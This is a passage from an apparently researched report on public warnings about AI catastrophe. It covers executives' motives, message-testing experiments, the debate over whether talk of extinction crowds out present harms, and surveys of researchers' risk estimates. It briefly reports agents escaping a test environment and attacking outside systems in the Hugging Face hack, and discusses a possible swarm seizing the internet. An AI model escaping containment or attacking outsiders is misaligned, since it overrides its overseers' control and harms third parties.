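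The third reply is that such a plot would be very stupid, and events since September support it. The executives have drawn a public rebuke from the president and a lawsuit, and Washington now sees them as a liability. Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which would be odd if he were using fear to raise the price. But people do attempt stupid plans, and a warning that annoys senators can also impress investors, at a time when OpenAI was still seeking its $30 billion.

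### Whether they are an attempt at capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs that a large company can absorb. A company with revenue of $50 billion could easily pay for a hypothetical evaluation team that costs $10 million a year, but the same team would bankrupt a company with revenue of $5 million. Sacks worried especially about the many small custom models that businesses build for themselves.

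Lawmakers can address much of this objection by choosing a suitable threshold. California's SB 53 already exempts smaller firms from most of its duties, and Amodei was also writing about frontier developers. VandeHei and Allen also note the opposite complaint, that small models are dangerous because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Governor Newsom vetoed California's first bill partly for that reason. An exemption for small models would satisfy Sacks but make the law easier to evade.

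Even with the exemption, a subtler kind of capture would remain. A limit on speed tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, and Anthropic is in front. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presents this as a merit, since companies will not accept a plan that ruins them, but a rival in fourth place could see it as a threat. The tighter limits Anthropic wants on distillation and chip exports would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Because Anthropic would gain from these policies, somebody else should set the limits, though its gain does not make the policies wrong.

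### Sincere people and untrustworthy companies

Karpf, who studies political communication and often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he objects to letting the industry police itself. He thinks people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

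The digital-rights group Fight for the Future also treats the danger as real and the companies as untrustworthy. These critics conclude that governments should regulate AI and should not let Anthropic write the rules, a position that neither the executives nor Sacks would welcome. Their position does not depend on what Amodei privately believes, because even an honest executive may have investors to satisfy and may be replaced by a less honest one.

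Amodei's theory of how to improve safety makes his motives especially hard to read. He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices because those practices attract good people. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the policy. He adds that this works better for a company in the lead. On this theory, almost anything that helps Anthropic commercially also helps safety, so observers who see it pursue customers, staff and investors cannot tell whether it is doing so for commercial gain or for safety. Only choices that hurt the company commercially, like the six-week delay, can show the difference, and outsiders have Amodei's word for that delay but no figure for what it cost.

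The warnings' accuracy has to be judged separately from the motives behind them, because a cynic can describe a real danger to sell shares and a sincere researcher can be wrong about dates. The Hugging Face hack is good evidence that agents can break out of a test and attack outsiders, but it does not show that a larger swarm could seize the whole internet. Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months puts that capability between March and September 2027, so people will soon be able to judge the forecast, at least in part. If no such swarm appears, sceptics will have a better case for calling this a false alarm than they had against the pause letter.

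### How much the insiders moved Washington

The administration had begun to control AI models before the employees' letter, Coxon's posts or Amodei's essays appeared, in response to models' demonstrated ability to break into computers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 16 July that fears about cyberattacks had forced officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It also reported that the same officials publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" but privately admitted that leaving the industry alone was untenable.

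Unlike outside campaigners, the insiders controlled the evidence. The public learned what Mythos could do because Anthropic announced it, and learned about the escape from the test environment because OpenAI disclosed it. A company can also delay disclosing an incident or keep it secret. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. Amodei's embedded evaluators would report incidents themselves, so executives would no longer have sole control over disclosure.

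## Experiments on which warnings persuade people and move them to act

Amodei and the other insiders could take their warnings directly to Washington, but most campaigns for a law also need the public. A warning may change what people believe about the danger, whether they support rules, or whether they act, such as by signing a petition or writing to a legislator. One of these changes does not guarantee the next. For example, a voter may decide that AI is more likely to kill everyone than she had thought, but keep supporting a regulator as before and never contact anybody.

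Since 2023, academics and campaigners have tested how warnings about AI affect all of these outcomes. Warnings of extinction make people think the danger is greater, but people rate them far below warnings about nearer harms when judging what would make them act. Very few of the experiments measured what people actually did.

### Beliefs about the danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on the subject, ran one of the earliest tests. It asked 500 Americans and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, showed them a news article or a video, and asked again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos had a larger effect than articles. The test had no control group, so part of the rise may have come from people seeing the same question twice and guessing which answer the researchers wanted.

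*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, then discussed counterarguments with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match before and after surveys for 89 of them. Those 89 people's average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if nobody restrained the companies, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

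The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which was only one step on a scale of seven ranges, from "roughly a coin flip" to "more likely than not". Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

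The participants had chosen to attend an evening talk about extinction, and 93 per cent of them already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. The results overstate the effect if people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave early. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about how AI might cause a catastrophe, and the fourth served as a control, which makes the results easier to trust. One article focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the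 control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers also found this article less credible, which limited its effect.

In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one danger of AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but the ones about a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

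The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. This story was imagined, while the others came from news reports. So an imagined future danger can be as compelling as real ones if readers can picture somebody suffering from it. Extinction is harder to present this way, because a story about one victim leaves out the scale that makes extinction worse than other disasters.

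### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Campaigners often cite famous people to make the danger believable. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious tested this approach on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened to a script. The script gave the warnings of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

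In August, Engagious gave participants an account of the Hugging Face hack instead of the executives' warnings. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, including to conservatives. The incident gave participants a reason to worry that did not depend on trusting a chief executive.

Engagious reports a "sizable" effect but doesn't say how large it was or how many people took part. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have made listeners more receptive. The document is also advice on how to build support for safety rules, so its writers were looking for a script that worked.

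Surprisingly few participants knew about the hack, so for most of them it became a focusing event only when a moderator told them about it.

### Support for rules

The same participants supported all six policies that Engagious put to them in July, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The recommended script includes government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them competently.

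Polls also find that people want rules without much persuasion. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 British adults in December 2025, found that 85 per cent wanted stronger laws on AI safety, so even an excellent warning can't raise support much.

In the United States, Roniger nonetheless found that all three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. The automatic summary of Roniger's Effective Altruism Forum post about the study therefore goes too far in stating that hope creates greater support for regulation.

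The hopeful article probably did well because its readers were more confident that regulation would work and found the article more credible. This fits Witte's model of fear appeals, in which people need to believe in a remedy. But fear was also associated with greater support for regulation, and the frightening article won the most support for a six-month pause. A campaigner who wants a regulator should therefore explain how it would work, while one who wants a pause may get further by frightening people.

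Roniger acknowledges the study's weaknesses, which include testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The study used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of an article could have caused a difference.

Warnings about present harms also raise support for regulation. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in November 2025, the economist Abel Brodeur and co-authors found that negative messages about AI's effect on the environment increased support for regulation, and that who delivered the message made little difference. But in the dial tests, the executives failed to persuade conservatives. One explanation is that people can judge a claim about electricity use largely on their own, whereas in July the main evidence for catastrophe was the executives' word.

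### Concern and attention over time

If most people already want rules, campaigners mainly need them to care enough to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of such concern in worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, but stayed very low overall. The Bletchley summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped at the same time.

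This suggests that a single death led more people to look up regulation than two years of warnings about extinction had. But search data are a crude measure. Google shows each term relative to the busiest point on the chart, so one very large spike makes smaller rises hard to see. Someone alarmed by the extinction statement may have searched for "ChatGPT dangers", or not searched at all. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that searches are volatile and do not necessarily predict sustained action.

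Reports conflict on how many people worry about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues put the share at around 60 per cent in various polls and describe it as "holding steady". According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, it fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The post cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take AI more seriously.

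The steady figure is much more credible. Seismic Foundation did survey that many people for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), but only once, in June 2025, and a single survey cannot measure a fall over two years. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for Seismic, wrote five months after the survey that concern was steady, in a paper arguing that talk of extinction does not mobilise people. A collapse in concern would have been their best evidence, so they would hardly have left it out.

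The two percentages may come from different questions. Suppose one pollster asks people whether losing control of AI concerns them, and 67 per cent say yes. Another asks them to pick their three greatest worries from a list of ten, and 36 per cent pick loss of control. The second figure is much lower even if nobody has changed their mind.

Steady concern is still a disappointing result for campaigners after so much publicity. People in Seismic's survey also ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among their concerns. All these figures predate the hack of Hugging Face. A survey of 2,055 British adults that King's College London and RAi UK commissioned in June 2026 found people becoming more cautious about AI, but it covered AI in general, not loss of control.

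### Ranking 18 messages

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling, a method called best-worst scaling or MaxDiff. A typical participant saw every message about three times.

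Here is an invented tally for a single question, which 20 people have answered about the same four messages:

| Message | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 9 | 2 | +7 |
| Children | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Weapons | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Extinction | 2 | 10 | −8 |

A message's score is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst. Making people choose has an advantage over asking them to rate each message from one to ten, because many people would give everything an eight.

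But the scores show only how the messages compare with one another. Twenty people who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages could have produced this tally, and so could 20 people who would never sign anything. The scores always add up to zero, so unless every message ties, at least one must have a negative score, however persuasive they all are. A message's score also depends on the other messages, so the extinction message would score higher against three dull ones about software standards.

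In the test, messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often chose the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of the six subjects. The messages about children performed most consistently, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording.

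Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower its average. A line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. The theme of weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions, beat extinction and appealed especially to Trump voters and the oldest participants, so the results don't show that people dislike all warnings of catastrophe. California and New York also wrote this kind of danger into their laws.

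The greatest weakness of these surveys is that people are often wrong about what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes an experiment in which people said that gentle, polite messages about the climate would motivate them. In a test on 350,000 Facebook users, however, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better. Surveys about AI may likewise understate the effect of messages about extinction and overstate the effect of messages about jobs.

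The researchers wanted to reduce catastrophic risk too, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail. But Seismic was already promoting a strategy based on jobs and relationships when it ran the test, and another author worked for Blue State, a campaign agency. Independent researchers should repeat the test with different messages.

### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death defend themselves by dismissing the message or holding more tightly to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself seems unrealistic to them. Finally, people remember and respond better to things they can connect with their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so a parent finds it harder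 to imagine than a child confiding in a chatbot.

They took these explanations from research on other subjects and acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI. Some of the other experiments fit them poorly. Roniger's frightening article raised readers' sense of the risk more than the hopeful one did, which should not have happened if reminders of death made people dismiss a message. Readers of the frightening article were also somewhat more willing than the control group to look for information about AI risks and talk about them. Reading about a death from a nerve agent did not put people off either.

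The argument from personal experience is more convincing, but *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy although no viewer had lived through such a war. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, a real incident might help make danger from AI seem familiar, as the account of the Hugging Face hack did in the dial tests.

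They conclude that campaigners should start with harms people already recognise and use the resulting pressure to win broader rules. For example, outrage over a teenager's suicide could lead to compulsory testing and audits, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that legislators might only set an age limit for chatbots.

### A British trial of willingness to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered, randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The lab scored each harm by how willing it made readers to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score.

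The environment's score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index to its strongest harm. If so, extinction's score of 14 is relative to the environment's and is not the percentage of people who would act on a warning about extinction, though it is still far lower. Some caution is sensible because the LessWrong post is a second-hand account by someone who argues against leading with extinction. Besides reporting a doubtful trend in concern, the post replaces Trippenbach and colleagues' point about personal experience with one about stories that need a hero and a victim.

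More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial, which is better evidence of action than a stated intention. But this figure covers all participants, so it does not show which harm moved people to sign. Signing a petition at the end of a survey also takes much less effort than finding and signing one unprompted.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for. These are associations, and someone who already distrusts technology companies may be both angrier and more willing to sign. Extinction may produce little anger because no one has caused it yet, while a company that raises a town's electricity bills is easier to blame. Fear was useful in Roniger's experiment, but that experiment measured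 support for a pause and intention to learn more, not petition signing.

Before the trial, the lab's director had written in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that anger is a key ingredient of successful movements. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donors, shows that its founder had worked with Extinction Rebellion and that the Climate Emergency Fund was among its recent donors. An organisation with this background might write a better text about the environment than about extinction. Preregistration makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, but it does not ensure that the texts are equally good. The proposal also lists the risk that messages which work in an experiment will fail in a real campaign.

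Climate research suggests that messages can change attitudes without moving people to act. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known approaches on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted attitudes, by one to four percentage points, but none increased donations. Few studies of AI have measured action as well as attitudes. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) did so by counting signatures on Change.org petitions in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs, but also found that making AI a political issue reduces its potential to mobilise people.

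### Why jobs lead in one study but not the other

Jobs came first in the American ranking but scored only 58 in the British trial, probably mainly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment among their six themes, so jobs were never compared with it. Jobs easily beat extinction in both studies, so the results are consistent with Americans and Britons ranking those two in the same order.

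The studies also measured different things. A best-worst test measures which message people find most compelling. Somebody who fears for their job will naturally choose the message about jobs, but may not act on that fear. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who retrains in response to a warning about jobs has taken it seriously, but has put no pressure on a developer.

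Place and timing may have contributed. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the strength of jobs partly to inflation and the cost of living in the United States. During the British trial, people's written answers showed more anger about children's safety in the week when the scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok was at its peak. If a week's news can change what people are angry about, the ranking could easily differ between two countries and between trials five months apart. Campaigners should not assume that the environment will always come first in Britain.

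### A small march and local fights over data centres

The LessWrong post compares these findings with what people have done outside experiments. PauseAI's largest protest, in London on 28 February 2026, drew about 300 people. In a small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre, and the project was dropped.

Reports of the march's attendance differ. A volunteer who took part wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) that "thousands" had marched. PauseAI UK, which helped organise the march, gave the lower figure, which is more likely to be right because organisers usually have reason to exaggerate attendance. PauseAI UK also reports that it and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, were there in equal numbers. That would put about 150 people on PauseAI's side, though some of them may well have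 worried about existing harms too.

Even so, a march and a petition are hard to compare, because signing takes a minute and marching takes most of a day. The *Statement on Superintelligence* collected many times more signatures than the Pennsylvania petition, but it could draw on the whole world rather than one small town, and celebrities promoted it. A fair test would offer the same people two petitions, one about extinction and one about a data centre, and count the signatures on each.

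The wider movement against data centres is harder to dismiss, because it has imposed greater costs than any campaign about extinction. According to the post, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against them in 2026. Local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

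These groups object to noise, water use, electricity bills and spoiled landscapes, which residents can observe for themselves. They also have an obvious remedy, because residents can attend the meeting where a local authority decides whether to refuse permission. People worried about superintelligence have no comparable meeting to attend. The difference in turnout may therefore be due as much to whether people think they can affect the outcome as to the subject of the warning.

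The residents' success may help people who want to slow AI development, since developers need data centres to train and run their models. But a company can build elsewhere, and a town's refusal does not make the company test its next model.

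## Tests of whether talk of extinction misleads people or crowds out other harms

Residents fighting a data centre and campaigners warning of extinction want the attention of many of the same reporters, donors and legislators. Since 2023 critics have argued that talk of extinction takes too much of that attention away from present harms, a claim known as the crowding-out argument or the distraction hypothesis. Some critics also say that the warnings mislead people about the danger. The two charges need separate tests, because whether a warning is true does not determine whether it takes attention away from other harms.

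### The argument for crowding out

Some of the first critics of the pause letter were researchers it had cited. Their 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", had warned about the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted people to discuss the harms of worker exploitation, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", which in their view lead people to imagine a sentient being behind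 the text and to blame the machine instead of its builder.

The letter's first questions were about propaganda and jobs, so their complaint that it addressed none of the ongoing harms goes too far. But its main demand was a pause in training larger models, which would have done nothing about the models companies were already selling. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

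Others took up the argument after the extinction statement. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said that people were using "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said the "sci-fi narrative" distracted from problems people could start working on immediately. That month, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee later took a similar view but, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, would not rule out catastrophic risks entirely.

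AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decision-making, has developed the argument furthest. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. When scientists linked smoking to disease in the 1950s, tobacco companies asked for more research to delay government action. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk up future dangers, which makes present ones look small and the executives look like the only people able to control their creations. This argument overlaps with the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, but the warnings could crowd out attention to present harms even if every executive were sincere.

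Müller and Spielkamp, two of Kayser-Bril's colleagues, give a reason to expect even sincere people to let extinction crowd out other harms. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* criticises longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. If a trillion people could live in the future, a one per cent chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than everybody alive today. Someone who decides by this calculation will put extinction ahead of almost any present harm, however much money is available. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously themselves, but that this method is "designed to override" other concerns.

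This is a good point about people who reason this way, but it applies much less to the wider group who sign warnings. The interviews with the pause letter's signatories showed that many cared mostly about present problems. A person can also worry about extinction purely for the sake of the eight billion people already alive.

### Three experiments with news headlines

For two years, people on both sides mostly asserted their position without testing it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) then reported three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

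The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second saw five about immediate risks, the third saw five about AI's benefits, and the control group saw none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that some would not be more lurid than others. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

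The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of the tests would be expected to look significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
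|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (scale of 1 to 5) | Not measured | +0.25* (1 to 5), +0.31 (1 to 10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* (1 to 5) | Not measured | +0.12 (1 to 5), +0.14 (1 to 10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Not measured | +0.36 (1 to 10) | +0.07 (1 to 10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | Not measured | −0.42 (1 to 10) | +0.11 (1 to 10) |

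The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, and in the first study they raised it. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although extinction would be a far larger harm, so the scale may have measured how seriously people took an outcome more than how large it would be.

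One result, however, may show the distraction that critics describe. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that only just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The third study did not reproduce this drop. Its figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely, at least among Americans. But half of the participants in the second study were British, and the third study included no Britons. The article's title is therefore a little firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as "mixed" for immediate harms.

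Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the study by saying he had been wrong to think that talk of extinction would distract people from other harms, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individuals' opinions, which the study measured, from advocacy groups' influence on policy, and thought the worry had not come true for either.

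The experiments can't show whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms in policymaking. Participants read five headlines once and answered within the same survey, whereas an editor or official may hear about extinction every week for years. Someone can also rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one hearing must choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators as open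 questions.

### Laws, grants and attention since 2023

If warnings about extinction had crowded out other harms, the effect should have appeared first in late 2023, after a spring and summer of such warnings. That October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned that talk of extinction was shifting "valuable resources and legislative attention" away from existing harms. At the end of the month President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and electoral interference. California's AI laws of 2024 likewise covered present harms, but not catastrophe.

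Funding for work on present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. In 2021 Timnit Gebru's research institute received $1 million over three years, and in 2023 it received $1.1 million over two years. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings, though the November pledge is less likely to.

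Google searches for algorithmic bias, for AI ethics and for copyright were also higher in the months after the warnings than in the months before, but searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell.

On this kind of evidence, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* judges the claims of distraction "largely unsupported". That is a fair verdict on the strong claim that present harms lost attention or money. The weaker claim is that they would have gained more without the warnings, and rising totals cannot refute it. ChatGPT brought money and attention to every subject connected with AI, so a cause could grow quickly and still get a smaller share than it would otherwise have had. Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had directed to AI safety research. Nobody knows how much of that would have gone to work on discrimination, rather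 than to an unrelated cause such as malaria, if its donors had never worried about extinction.

Other cases fit the critics' account better. At Bletchley, where civil society groups complained of exclusion, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned dangers related to extinction or catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Müller and Spielkamp add that in 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access to policymakers, but not that Heinrich neglected other harms because of it.

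Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed a few months later to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but someone who wanted to protect European companies from regulation could have done the same without believing the extinction warnings. The act the European Parliament approved in March 2024 also covers AI used in hiring and policing, so the warnings did not stop it from addressing present harms.

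Kayser-Bril also takes the executives' failure to observe the pause proposed in a 2023 letter as a sign of duplicity. The argument holds for Elon Musk, who signed the letter and then founded an AI company, but not for the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed it.

### How to test crowding out in an institution

A proper test would compare what an institution did about present harms after a warning about extinction with what it would have done without one. The nearest model is Schiff and Schiff's email experiment with more than 7,300 US state legislators' offices, but a test of crowding out would need a second message. Researchers could send half the offices a briefing on extinction and the other half neutral background on AI. A month later, a different organisation would invite every office to a session on discrimination in hiring.

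If 8 per cent of the offices that received the neutral text accepted the invitation, but only 6 per cent of those that read about extinction did, the gap would be good evidence of crowding out. With some 3,650 offices in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference that large. If 10 per cent of the second group accepted instead, the warning would have drawn offices towards AI as a whole. Researchers could then follow both groups for a legislative session and count the hearings and bills on each topic, since any harm to the public would arise there.

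Foundations could run a similar test on themselves by giving some reviewers a paper on extinction before they divide a fixed budget among proposals. Newsrooms are harder to test, because no editor would let a researcher decide at random what to cover. Researchers could instead check whether stories on biased algorithms became rarer in the weeks after a sudden event, such as the publication of the extinction statement. They would have to compare those stories with coverage of a similar subject outside AI, such as social media and children, in case a busy month for news had reduced both.

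The result might differ between institutions. A parliamentary timetable is almost fixed, so a bill on one danger can displace a bill on another. But the number of AI bills can grow. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) reports that US state legislatures had more than 90 before them in mid-2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024. Crowding out is therefore more plausible late in the legislative process, when a few bills compete for a vote, than early on.

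### What AI researchers believe

A warning misleads people about AI if it moves their beliefs away from what the evidence supports. Testing for this requires a standard to compare their beliefs with, which for extinction is usually the opinion of AI researchers.

The best-known survey, conducted in 2023, covered 2,778 researchers and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the researchers saw at least a one-in-ten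 chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey therefore supports both a campaigner's claim that close to half of researchers put the danger at one in ten or more and a sceptic's claim that the typical researcher puts it at one in twenty.

Kauk asked 241 AI models the same question in November 2026. The table compares their answers and the researchers' with the estimates that members of the public gave before and after hearing a warning.

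| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 500 Americans and Dutch people, before and after an article or video | Extinction within a century | Not given | 13.5%, then 20.3% |
| 89 people at the Harvard event, before and after | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, if nobody restrains the companies | 50%, then 70% | 50.5%, then 56.9% |
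| 241 AI models | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% | 10.2% |

The ordinary participants in the second row started slightly below the researchers' mean and ended slightly above it. This shift was small compared with the disagreement among the researchers. The Harvard audience was far above the researchers before Nate Soares spoke, so his talk cannot explain most of the gap. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to who chose to come and partly to their question, which assumed that nobody restrains the companies. They also note that AI had advanced greatly in the intervening two years.

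The models' answers matter because people now ask chatbots about AI risk. Nearly all the models gave figures close to 10 per cent, which is about twice the researchers' median and doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Kauk warns that the models may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans".

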